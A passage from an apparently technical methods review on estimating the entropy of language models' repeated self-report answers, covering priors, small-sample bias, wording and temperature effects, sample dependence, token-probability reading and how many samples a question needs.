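After a unanimous result, the estimates from the two priors designed to be flat on entropy differ by more than a factor of two. The mixture gives the lower estimate because priors with a very small α put extra weight near zero entropy. Nemenman and colleagues mention this flaw in a footnote. It didn't affect their simulations, where the data always favored larger values of α, but they left open whether it would matter for real data. It does matter for ten identical self-reports. With two options, the exactly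 flat prior is easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the mixture.

Archer and colleagues extended the mixture to cases where the number of possible answers is unknown, so the extension adds nothing when the options are a fixed list. They replaced the Dirichlet prior with the Pitman–Yor process, which allows for infinitely many categories. One of its parameters controls how concentrated the probabilities are, and another controls how slowly they fall off among rare categories. Mixing over both parameters again makes the prior on expected entropy roughly flat. The estimate is guaranteed to be finite if the number of samples exceeds the number of distinct answers by at least two. Ten free-text self-reports meet this condition if they fall into eight or fewer groups of meaning.

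### Credible intervals

The posterior covers a range of entropies, so a researcher can report an interval as well as an average. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The simplest way to find one is to draw several thousand sets of probabilities from the posterior, calculate the entropy of each, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For nine "yes" answers and one "no", the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.98 bits with a uniform prior and from 0.09 to 0.96 bits with the Jeffreys prior. Both intervals cover most of the possible range. The estimates and corrections for this result, including 0.595 and 0.516 bits, differ little by comparison.

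After ten "yes" answers, it makes more sense to start the interval at zero and report only an upper limit. The 95% limit is 0.79 bits with the uniform prior and 0.66 bits with the Jeffreys prior. An interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end would always exclude zero, even for a model that never says "no", because a continuous prior gives no probability to an entropy of exactly zero. Upper limits can also be calculated without a prior.

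Some software instead reports the posterior mean plus or minus two standard deviations. With a uniform prior and ten "yes" answers, the standard deviation is 0.23 bits, so that interval would start at −0.10 bits, even though entropy cannot be negative. Archer and colleagues show the same fault in a simulated low-entropy example with 100 samples, where the true posterior was strongly skewed. Percentiles are safer for near-unanimous self-reports.

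### Learning the prior from a whole questionnaire

A questionnaire offers a way to choose α from data. If forty of fifty yes/no questions come out unanimous, the model evidently tends to give steady answers, and an estimate for any one question can take that into account. A hierarchical model does this by treating the questions' answer distributions as draws from one shared prior with an unknown α. For a single question, the probability of the counts is

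P(counts | α) = [N! × Γ(Kα) / (Γ(α)^K × Γ(N + Kα))] × Π Γ(n_k + α) / n_k!

where Γ is the gamma function and the product Π runs over the options. Multiplying these probabilities across questions shows how well each α explains the questionnaire. The researcher can then use the best value or average over all plausible ones.

*The Distribution of Phoneme Frequencies across the World's Languages* (2026) uses a simpler method for a similar purpose. It corrects the observed entropy of a language's sounds for small-sample bias, then finds the α whose expected entropy matches the corrected value. The same method would work for a questionnaire's average entropy. Without the correction, α would be too small, and the prior would inherit the plug-in estimate's bias.

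The choice of α has large effects on yes/no questions with ten samples each:

| Shared α | Questions with unanimous answers | Estimate for ten "yes" (bits) | Estimate for nine "yes", one "no" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

These estimates are better on average if the questions are alike, but they pull the estimates for unusual questions toward the rest. For example, if a model answers most of a questionnaire with complete consistency but says "no" to one question about distress 10% of the time, ten samples of that question have a 35% chance of being unanimous. The shared prior then puts its entropy at 0.05 bits, when the true value is 0.469. The opposite error can be larger. If a model gives mixed answers to almost every question but always says "yes" to one, the estimate for that question is 0.78 bits after ten samples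 and still 0.40 after fifty.

Researchers often most want to find the exceptional question. Fitting separate priors to groups of similar questions helps them find it, as does printing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. A more flexible prior could give each option its own α, which would suit a refusal category that the model rarely uses. It would suit "yes" and "no" less well if some items are reverse-worded, because "yes" then means different things on different questions.

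Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested a related form of pooling. They used the entropy of repeated answers to detect false statements by three open models on four sets of questions. They grouped the answers by meaning, so K was unknown. They used 200 prompts to estimate how K varies, then applied the result to 800 others. Their Bayesian estimate separated true from false answers better than the plug-in estimate in all twelve combinations of model and question set. The average gain in AUC was 0.07 with two samples per prompt and 0.02 with five.

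That gain can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the estimator also used the probability that the model assigned to each sampled text. Ciosek and colleagues describe this as key to their good results, but these probabilities are often unavailable for closed models. The study suggests that prior information helps most when there are very few samples, and that its value drops quickly as samples are added.

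### The objection from large option sets

Jiao and colleagues argue that Dirichlet smoothing doesn't solve the problem of entropy estimation. They studied each estimator's error on the answer distribution where that error is largest. For smoothed shares and the posterior mean, as for the plug-in estimate, this worst-case error shrinks to zero only if the number of samples grows much faster than the number of options, K. The best known estimators only require the number of samples to grow much faster than K / ln K, and no choice of α lowers the requirement for the Dirichlet methods to that level.

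Their theorem for the posterior mean gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. With 1,000 options, 100 samples and a uniform prior, the root mean squared error for the worst distribution is at least 0.31 nats, or 0.45 bits. These proofs concern priors with a fixed α, so they don't apply to the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek mixture.

Little of this carries over directly to self-reports with two to seven options. The theorem for the posterior mean requires K to be at least 2(N + 1), which allows at most two samples on a seven-point scale. The advantage of K / ln K over K also matters little here, since ln 7 is about 2 and the theory ignores constant factors of that order. Jiao and colleagues note that when K is fixed and N keeps growing, classical theory shows the plug-in estimate to be optimal. The posterior mean converges to the same value. De Gregorio and colleagues observe that all the popular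 estimators are satisfactory once samples far outnumber options.

However, ten samples on a seven-point scale don't far outnumber the options, so the underlying worry applies here. The next table gives the normalized entropy estimated from ten identical answers under three priors.

| Options | Uniform | Jeffreys | α = 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

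If a model gives the same answer ten times on a seven-point scale, a uniform prior adds seven imaginary answers, six of them on points the model never chose, and the estimated normalized entropy is 0.58. Setting α to 1/K limits the prior to one imaginary answer in total, which makes it the most defensible of the three priors for longer scales. It lowers the estimate only slightly when the answers are spread out. For ten answers divided evenly over a five-point scale, it gives a normalized entropy of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the uniform prior.

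## How wording, temperature and dependence between samples change the entropy

Answer entropy describes a model under particular conditions. If a model says "yes" 90% of the time to one wording of a question at temperature 1, its entropy for that wording and temperature is 0.469 bits. Listing "no" before "yes", lowering the temperature or repeating the question within one conversation can each change the distribution of answers and its entropy. Bias corrections and priors don't remove these differences, because they are used to estimate the entropy of whatever distribution the samples came from.

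*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wordings and repetitions as random draws, so averaging over more of them reduces their effects. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed within a study, so extra samples don't reduce their effects. A researcher can only repeat the study with other temperatures or models and report how much the result changes.

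### Six wordings of the same question

The usual way to separate the effect of wording from random variation comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They presented 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, to 28 models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die.

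Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in three formats. The model had to choose A or B, repeat its preferred option word for word, or say whether it preferred one action over the other. Each format presented the two actions in both orders, giving six wordings. They sampled at temperature 1 and cleared the context before every question, drawing ten samples per wording for ambiguous scenarios and five for unambiguous ones.

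A set of rules then translated each response into one of the two actions. This matters because "A" stands for a different action when the order is reversed. If the researchers had counted letters, a model that always chose the same action would have seemed inconsistent. Answers to negated statements in a self-report questionnaire need the same kind of translation. Agreeing with "I have experiences" and disagreeing with "I do not have experiences" express the same position, and counting them as a "yes" and a "no" would add a full bit of spurious entropy.

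Models often contradict themselves on negated statements, even when their answers are coded correctly. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 17 models 693 questions from 39 questionnaires and found that most had low consistency when statements were negated.

### Within-wording and pooled entropy

Suppose a researcher uses W wordings, and p_w is the answer distribution under wording w. Scherrer and colleagues calculate entropy both before and after combining the wordings:

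within-wording entropy = (1/W) Σ H(p_w)

pooled entropy = H( (1/W) Σ p_w )

Within-wording entropy is how much the answers vary, on average, when the wording stays the same. Pooled entropy is how much they vary when the wording is also picked at random. The effect of wording is the pooled entropy minus the within-wording entropy.

Both figures are needed because models that behave differently can have the same pooled entropy. A model that always picks the first option listed answers "yes" when "yes" comes first and "no" when "no" comes first. Its entropy is zero within each wording and 1 bit when the two are pooled, so the wording effect is 1 bit. A model that answers at random whatever the wording also has a pooled entropy of 1 bit, but its within-wording entropy is 1 bit, so its wording effect is zero.

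If a model says "no" 10% of the time under one wording and 50% under another, its within-wording entropy is the average of 0.469 and 1, or 0.734 bits. The pooled share of "no" is 30%, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The wording effect is the difference between the two entropies, 0.147 bits.

The wording effect can't be negative, because entropy is concave. The effect equals the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each wording's distribution from the pooled distribution. Scherrer and colleagues report 1 minus this value as "question-form consistency".

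Six small models had high pooled entropy on the unambiguous scenarios, even though the right answer was obvious, and the split separated them into two groups. Three models from OpenAI were fairly certain under each wording but changed their answers between wordings, partly because of the order of the options. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, were uncertain under every wording.

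An option's position can affect answers so strongly that it hides every other influence. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* examined 43 models and found that all of them substantially favoured or avoided the option labeled "A". With the options in the census's original order, the entropy of base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) rose with model size. When their answers were averaged over the possible orders, normalized entropy was close to 1 regardless of model size or question. Near-maximum entropy in answers pooled across orders can therefore come from a fixed position bias as well as from indecision about the content.

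*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* randomized the option order and phrasing of opinion questions for each call. This made GPT-4o's answers vary more and reduced the gap between the combined answers and human survey results by 21%. The extra variation came from the different wordings, so it would count toward pooled entropy but not within-wording entropy.

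Wording can also matter as much as the choice of model. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions about values. For each model, they added the standard deviation of its answers across ten random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the system prompt. This sum exceeded the standard deviation between models in 49 of 117 usable cases. Adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise, as they acknowledge, and so inflates the count.

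Pooled entropy also depends on which wordings the researcher includes and how much weight each gets. For the model that always picks the first option, three wordings in each order give a pooled entropy of 1 bit, but five in one order and one in the other give 0.65 bits. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six wordings equally. They note that nobody knows how often real users would phrase a question in each way, so the researcher has to choose the weights. For option order, the obvious choice is to use every order equally often.

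### Small samples exaggerate the effect of wording

Scherrer and colleagues estimated all these quantities by plugging in the observed shares, so their estimates have the plug-in method's bias. The bias differs between the two entropies because each within-wording entropy is based on five or ten samples, while the pooled entropy is based on 30 to 60 samples from all six wordings.

When both answers are in play, the leading term puts the within-wording figure too low by about 0.14 bits at five samples and 0.07 at ten. The pooled figure is too low by only about 0.02 or 0.01. Subtracting one from the other makes the wording effect look too large. If the wordings have no real effect, the excess is approximately

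0.72 × (K − 1) × (W − 1) / (W × N) bits

where N is the number of samples per wording. For six wordings of a yes/no question, this is 0.12 bits with five samples and 0.06 with ten. Adding wordings without adding samples to each one makes the excess slightly larger.

The next table gives exact averages for models whose answers don't depend on wording, so the true effect is zero in every row. Entropies are in bits.

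| Share of "no" | Samples per wording | Average within-wording estimate | Average pooled estimate | Apparent wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.832 | 0.976 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.923 | 0.988 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.316 | 0.443 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.385 | 0.457 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.02 |

The bias is small when the model is nearly certain under each wording, and it disappears for the model that always picks the first option. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent if its wording effect exceeded 0.4 bits, which is well above any value in the table. The bias could have pushed a borderline model over that threshold, but it couldn't have produced the clearest cases of inconsistency. The bias matters more in their comparison of the two sets of scenarios. The unambiguous scenarios had half as many samples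 per wording, so their within-wording entropies would be lower even if the models were equally uncertain about both sets, which is one reason to keep sample sizes equal.

The problem is worst with one sample per wording, because a single answer always has a plug-in entropy of zero and all of the pooled entropy then looks like an effect of wording. Studies that use variance instead of entropy have the same problem. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much benchmark scores change when the prompt does, therefore treats its estimate of the prompt's contribution as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured the two sources separately. For the number of ideas that models produced, repeated sampling of the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variance and differences between prompts for 4%. A study that ran each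 prompt once could have attributed much of that 34% to differences between prompts.

One remedy is to apply the Miller–Madow correction to each entropy separately, using its own number of samples. Another is to shuffle the answers among the wordings many times, keeping the number per wording the same, and recalculate the effect after each shuffle. Shuffling removes any connection between answers and wording, so the recalculated effects show how large an effect chance alone produces.

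Suppose one wording gets nine "yes" answers and one "no", and a second gets seven "yes" and three "no". The entropy within each wording averages 0.675 bits and the entropy of the pooled answers is 0.722 bits, so the apparent effect of wording is the difference, 0.047 bits. Randomly shuffling the twenty answers between the wordings gives an average effect of 0.044 bits, and 58% of shuffles give an effect at least as large as the observed one. These answers are therefore no evidence that wording matters, even though the share of "no" is three times as high for the second wording.

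### Invalid answers counted as even splits

Scherrer and colleagues left out responses that they couldn't match to either action. If a model gave no valid answer under one wording of a scenario, they set the probability of each action to 0.5. This even split favors neither action, but it gives that wording an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two actions.

For example, a model might choose the same action every time under five of six wordings and refuse every time under the sixth. With the 50/50 rule, its within-wording entropy is 0.167 bits, its pooled entropy is 0.414 bits and its wording effect is 0.247 bits. If the researcher instead leaves out the sixth wording and reports the refusals separately, all three figures are zero.

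This probably had little effect on most of the 2023 results, since around 1% or less of most models' answers were invalid. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2, refused more often on the ambiguous scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues had already reduced refusals by telling the models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot". That instruction is also part of the test conditions, and it would be questionable in a study of self-reports, where a refusal may be the model's usual answer. Nguyen and Ahmad used a safer rule. They marked a model's sampling spread as undefined when it gave fewer than two valid answers, so that a refusal could not be mistaken for perfect stability or indecision.

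### Temperature

If a model answers with a single token, the odds between two answers at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T, so the effect of temperature on entropy is easy to calculate. The table starts from the running example, where the odds are 9 to 1 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Odds of "yes" to "no" | Share of "no" | Entropy (bits) | Chance that ten samples all say "yes" |
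|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% | 0.095 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 23 to 1 | 4.2% | 0.249 | 65% |
| 1.0 | 9 to 1 | 10% | 0.469 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 4.3 to 1 | 18.8% | 0.697 | 13% |
| 2.0 | 3 to 1 | 25% | 0.811 | 6% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the entropy almost in half for the same model and question. Published studies often use temperatures this far apart. For example, Scherrer and colleagues sampled at 1, while Balani and Panda's study of reports of experience used 0.7. Entropies from two such studies can't be compared directly.

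When each answer is a single token, a researcher can convert the observed odds from one temperature to another by raising them to the power of the old temperature divided by the new one. Nine "yes" answers and one "no" at temperature 0.7 correspond to odds of 4.7 to 1 at temperature 1, which give an entropy of 0.673 bits. The conversion carries over the sampling error in the original ten answers, and it gives nothing useful when they are unanimous. It also fails if the model writes out reasoning first, because temperature then changes the reasoning as well as the answer.

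Raising the temperature doesn't always produce variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked GPT-4o to pick between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. On some of these tasks, the scores of the top two tokens differed by 14 nats or more, or odds of over a million to one. Turning a 14-nat difference into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17. OpenAI's API allowed at most 2, which would give the two options an entropy of only 0.01 bits.

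Temperature also changes the wording effect. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probability of "no" is 45% with one option order and 55% with the other. The wording effect is then only 0.007 bits. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more likely answer, so it says "yes" every time in one order and "no" every time in the other, and the effect is 1 bit. Using temperature 0 removes sampling noise from a comparison of wordings, but it can turn a small difference in probability into a complete reversal of the answer.

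Other sampling settings can remove rare answers altogether. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a model that gives "yes" a probability of exactly 0.9 and "no" the remaining 0.1 would never output "no", and its answer entropy would fall from 0.469 bits to zero. A paper should report top-p along with the temperature.

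### When ten answers are not ten samples

The formulas for bias assume that samples are independent draws from one distribution. If any two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the observed share varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent samples:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ten answers and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of answers is 5.3, so the expected bias for a yes/no question is about 0.14 bits instead of 0.07.

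Response caching is the extreme case of dependence between samples. Some software stores a model's response and returns it whenever the same request comes in again. Ten requests then produce one answer and nine copies, so the correlation is 1 and the plug-in estimate of entropy is always zero. The prompt caching that companies offer reuses the computation for the input text, but the model can still draw a new answer.

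A fixed random seed can have nearly the same effect. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on questions about compass directions. Llama-3 7B, the only one they ran on their own computer, gave identical results whenever they fixed the seed. The models they reached over the internet were not all deterministic, even with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. Blackwell and colleagues recommend those settings for benchmarks because they reduce the number of repetitions needed for a precise score, but in a study of answer entropy they would suppress the variation that the researcher wants to measure.

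Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, and its answers to every question had a standard deviation of zero across ten repetitions. They describe that figure as a lower bound on the model's sampling noise. The same model's answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale across rewordings of a question about homosexuality.

#### Answers from one conversation

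Repeating a question within one conversation makes the answers depend on each other in a less predictable way. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models the same questions 30 times in fresh conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation, shuffling the options each time. When GPT-4o was asked for a random choice, its top answer made up 77% of the fresh samples but only 29% of the answers within a conversation. Choosing evenly among the two, four or ten options offered would also give an average of 29%. The model's earlier answers were in its context, and it apparently balanced them out.

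The change was smaller on questions about preferences and opinions, which are closer to self-reports. GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 89% to 68%. In both cases, treating the 30 turns as independent samples would have overestimated the entropy of the model's answer to a fresh question.

Earlier answers can also influence later ones. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge a series of different items in one conversation and found that a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers shifted the next verdict in the same direction. Five turns of history had as much effect as fifty, so keeping conversations short doesn't solve the problem. Negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones, and even a balanced history shifted the models toward "no". Ambiguous items shifted the most, and questions about a model's own experience are arguably ambiguous in the same way.

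The two studies have opposite results, probably because repeating one question encourages varied answers while judging a series of items encourages consistent ones. In both cases, the answers come from a different distribution than answers from fresh conversations would, and increasing N doesn't reduce that difference.

#### Changes to the model during a study

If the company changes the model partway through sampling, the answers can come from different distributions even when each conversation is fresh. Suppose a model says "no" 10% of the time before an update and 50% of the time afterwards, and a researcher draws half of the samples before the update and half after. The researcher is then estimating the entropy of the mixture, which is 0.881 bits, although the model's entropy was 0.469 bits before the update and 1 bit after it. The arithmetic is the same as for two wordings, but here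 the researcher doesn't know there were two conditions.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, warns that this kind of drift looks like noise and that researchers have to test for it. A simple check is to compare the first half of the samples with the second half. Mixing the order of the wordings also helps, because if a study runs one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, an overnight model update will look like an effect of wording.

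Scherrer and colleagues collected their ten samples for ambiguous scenarios in two batches of five. They acknowledged that models behind an API might change during the survey and recorded the time of each query, which lets others check for a change later. Nguyen and Ahmad also note that models may be updated without notice, but they saw no drift when they compared their data from closed models with later results.

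The service used to access a model can affect results, as can the date. Blackwell and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's own. The average scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a small difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.013). They recommend recording the service, model version, settings and date of every experiment.

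### Reading the probabilities directly

If a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can calculate the entropy without sampling. The model processes the question once, and the researcher reads the probability of each possible answer at the point where the answer would begin. Putting those probabilities into the entropy formula gives the exact entropy for that wording, with no sampling bias to correct.

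Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) did this for moral choices in *Dropouts in Confidence*. They gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, with the outcomes labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". They started each answer with the word "Case", so the next token was nearly always "1" or "2". Those two tokens had a combined probability of 0.984 on average, which the researchers rescaled to 1 before calculating the entropy in bits. Supplying the first word makes the probabilities easy to read but leaves the model almost no chance to refuse.

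Kwon and colleagues split total entropy into two parts with the same formula that separates wording from sampling, but they averaged over scenarios instead of wordings. A model that always chooses Case 1 in half of the dilemmas and always chooses Case 2 in the other half would have a total entropy of 1 bit. We would expect this from a model that responds to the details of each case, but the same value across six wordings of one dilemma would suggest inconsistency.

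Martorell and Bianchi studied self-reported ratings from 0 to 9 by reading the probabilities of the digit tokens. Several tokens can stand for the same digit, for instance with and without a space in front, so the researchers added up the probabilities for each digit and rescaled the ten totals to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the digits had 99.9% of the probability on average, but only 72% in one answer.

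Their rating, however, is the average digit, which discards the spread. A model that is certain to answer 5 and one that is equally likely to answer 2 or 8 would both get a rating of 5, but their entropies would be 0 and 1 bit, respectively. Calculating answer entropy requires the probabilities of all ten digits, which Martorell and Bianchi's method already produces when calculating the rating.

They do report a different kind of entropy, which measures how spread out each model's ratings of each state were across 1,000 points in different conversations. Averaged over models, the entropy for the four states ranged from 0.85 to 1.54 bits with the average digit and from 0.87 to 1.69 bits with one sampled digit. Always taking the most probable digit, as a temperature of zero does, gave only 0.53 to 1.06 bits. These figures combine variation between conversations with the model's uncertainty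 at any one point, so they don't show how a model would answer if asked the same question again. They do show that a temperature of zero hides much of the variation.

Reading the probabilities directly removes only the sampling error. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state, and they note that other formats might give different results. They also compressed the models to save memory, which can change the probabilities slightly. For instruction-tuned models, *My Answer is C* found that the first-token probabilities don't match the answers the models write out. For example, a model might give "A" the highest probability among the listed letters but begin its reply with "I'm not able to say". A small set of ordinary samples can show whether this is happening.

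Closed models often don't provide the probabilities, which is why Scherrer and colleagues had to sample. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* could get only the five most probable tokens from OpenAI's API, so it had to guess the probability of any missing option, using the smallest listed probability or the probability left over, whichever was smaller. Rare answers supply much of the entropy of a lopsided distribution, so these guesses can change the result considerably.

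Reasoning creates a more basic difficulty, because the answer probability varies from one chain of reasoning to the next. Suppose half of a model's chains lead to a 99% probability of "yes" and the other half to a 1% probability. Someone who reads the probabilities after any one chain will find an entropy of 0.08 bits and conclude that the model is nearly certain. But over many conversations the model would say "yes" half the time, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit.

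The entropy after each chain of reasoning is 0.08 bits, so averaging these entropies doesn't help. The researcher has to average the probabilities and then calculate the entropy, as with pooled wordings. This requires repeated samples of the reasoning instead of the answer, so estimates from small studies are still biased downward. The method is somewhat more precise than counting answers if more than one answer remains likely after the reasoning, but here the reasoning almost determines the answer, so ten probabilities provide little more information than ten answers.

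## How many samples one question needs

The number of samples a question needs depends on what the researcher wants to learn. About fifteen are enough to make the bias in the entropy of yes/no answers small. A reasonably narrow interval around that entropy takes a hundred or more. Reliably distinguishing a model that gives the minority answer 10% of the time from one that gives it 20% of the time takes about 190 samples from each. For some of these purposes, fewer samples per question are needed when the researcher averages over a whole questionnaire.

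### Keeping the bias small

The leading term of the bias is 0.72(K − 1)/N bits. To keep it under 0.05 bits, N must be more than 14.4 times K − 1. A yes/no question therefore needs 15 samples, a question with five options needs 58, and one with seven needs 87. A refusal category adds one to K, so a yes/no question with refusals needs 29.

The leading term is an approximation. With 15 samples, the exact bias is 0.050 bits for an even split but 0.056 for the running example's 10% minority, which needs 17 samples to get below 0.05. A researcher who wants a guarantee for every answer distribution can use Paninski's bound, which gives 29, 114 and 171 samples for two, five and seven options. This is probably excessive for most self-reports. A model that uses only two points of a seven-point scale has the bias of a yes/no question, although nobody can know this before sampling.

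On a single question, random variation causes more error than bias does, so an estimate with little bias can still be inaccurate. In the running example with 15 samples, bias accounts for only about 5% of the expected squared error, and the typical error of a single study is 0.26 bits, more than half of the true entropy.

### The standard error and where it breaks down

Entropy is the average surprise of an answer, so the variance of the plug-in estimate is roughly the variance of the surprise divided by the number of samples:

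variance ≈ [Σ p_k (log p_k)² − H²] / N

For a yes/no question with a minority share p, this simplifies to

variance ≈ p(1 − p) × [log₂((1 − p)/p)]² / N

in squared bits. Nine "yes" answers and one "no" give 0.09 × 3.17² / 10, or 0.090. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.30 bits, which is close to the exact standard deviation of 0.31 for a model with a true minority share of 10%.

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from −0.12 to 1.06 bits, beyond both ends of the possible range. The interval assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which is true only for large samples. *Some asymptotic behaviors for the plug-in estimator of entropy* (Miao and Yu, 2024) proves that the errors approach a bell curve as the sample grows, even when the number of options grows with it. Ten samples are far from that limit. For the 10% model, these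 intervals contain the true entropy in only 58% of ten-sample studies.

The formula fails for an even split, where the ratio of the two shares is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Five "yes" answers and five "no" therefore give an entropy of 1 bit with a standard error of zero. Yet a model that says "no" 30% of the time, with a true entropy of 0.881 bits, produces that split in one study out of ten. The entropy curve is flat at its peak, so the effect of a small error in the share depends mainly on the square of that error, which the formula leaves out.

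Adding a second term, (K − 1)/(2N²) squared nats, restores most of the missing variance. The term appears in *New confidence interval methods for Shannon index* (Palma, Zocchi and colleagues, 2022) and in *Diversity of Classes*, a help page for the statistics program StatsDirect. For ten evenly split answers, it gives a standard error of 0.10 bits, compared with an exact standard deviation of 0.11 bits for an evenly split model.

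The extra term doesn't help after a unanimous result, so a researcher who sees ten identical answers needs a different method. Both sources define K as the number of options that appear in the sample, which is 1 here, so both terms are zero and the result is "0 bits, plus or minus 0". *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same fault in error bars for accuracy scores. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, some of the standard error bars had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

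### What a unanimous result rules out

If a model says "no" with probability q, the chance that N samples are all "yes" is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the exact 95% upper limit on the minority share:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a model answers "yes" ten times in a row, the upper limit on its share of "no" answers is 25.9%, because a model with a higher share would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The entropy at that limit is 0.83 bits, so ten identical answers are compatible with a model whose answers vary a great deal.

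| Identical answers | Upper limit on minority share | Upper limit on entropy, yes/no | Upper limit on entropy, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.83 | 1.34 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The limits for five options are higher because the model might spread its minority answers evenly over the other four. Identifying each minority answer would then take 2 more bits, which adds 2q bits to the yes/no limit.

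Five identical answers rule out almost nothing, because the upper limit on the minority share is still 45%, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.99 bits. This matters for studies that use five runs per query, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

Beyond about thirty samples, the limit on the share is close to 3/N, so ten times as many samples make it about ten times smaller. The limit on entropy falls more slowly because the entropy curve is steep near zero. It falls by a factor of only 4.3 between ten and a hundred identical answers, and getting it below 0.1 bits takes about 230.

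Some programs report a two-sided limit, which uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 in the formula. For ten answers, this raises the limit from 26% to 31%. Either limit is defensible, but a paper should report which one it used.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) counts a model as consistent on a multiple-choice question if it matches a guesser that is right 99% of the time. Such a guesser gets all ten answers right in 90% of sets of ten, but a guesser that is right 93% of the time also does so in 48% of sets. Ten correct answers therefore can't establish a rate of 99%, which takes 299 correct answers in a row to establish with 95% confidence.

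### Intervals when the answers are mixed

When both answers appear, the simplest approach is to find an interval for the minority share and convert its ends to entropies. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for shares. It contains every share p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from p rather than the observed share. This keeps the interval between 0 and 1 and prevents it from having zero width. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

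For nine "yes" answers and one "no", the Wilson interval for the share of "no" runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. The entropies at those shares, 0.13 and 0.97 bits, are the ends of the entropy interval. If the interval for the share includes 50%, where entropy is highest, the entropy interval instead runs from the smaller of the two entropies to 1 bit.

| Samples | "No" answers | Interval for the share of "no" | Interval for entropy (bits) |
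|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2% to 40% | 0.13 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 3 | 3% to 26% | 0.22 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 6% to 17% | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% | 0.38 to 0.57 |

If a model gives the minority answer 10% of the time and is sampled ten times, the converted Wilson interval contains the true entropy in 93% of studies and the converted Clopper–Pearson interval in 99%, compared with 58% for the standard error method. However, both converted intervals cover most of the possible range.

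The standard error formula is more useful for planning a larger study. For a margin of plus or minus 0.1 bits, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.1, which takes about 350 samples in the running example. A margin of 0.2 bits takes about 90. The variance of a yes/no entropy is highest when the minority share is about 8%, so the running example is close to the worst case and these sample sizes are large enough for any yes/no question.

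Some studies choose the number of samples by checking when the estimates stabilize. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which measures how models' answers hold up when the context changes, found that estimates stabilized after about 20 samples per question and used 30 to be safe. Stability is a weak test of precision for a single question. After 20 samples, one more answer can move an observed share by at most five percentage points, so the estimate will look steady even if it is far from the truth. With three "no" answers in 30 samples, the entropy interval is still 0.6 bits wide.

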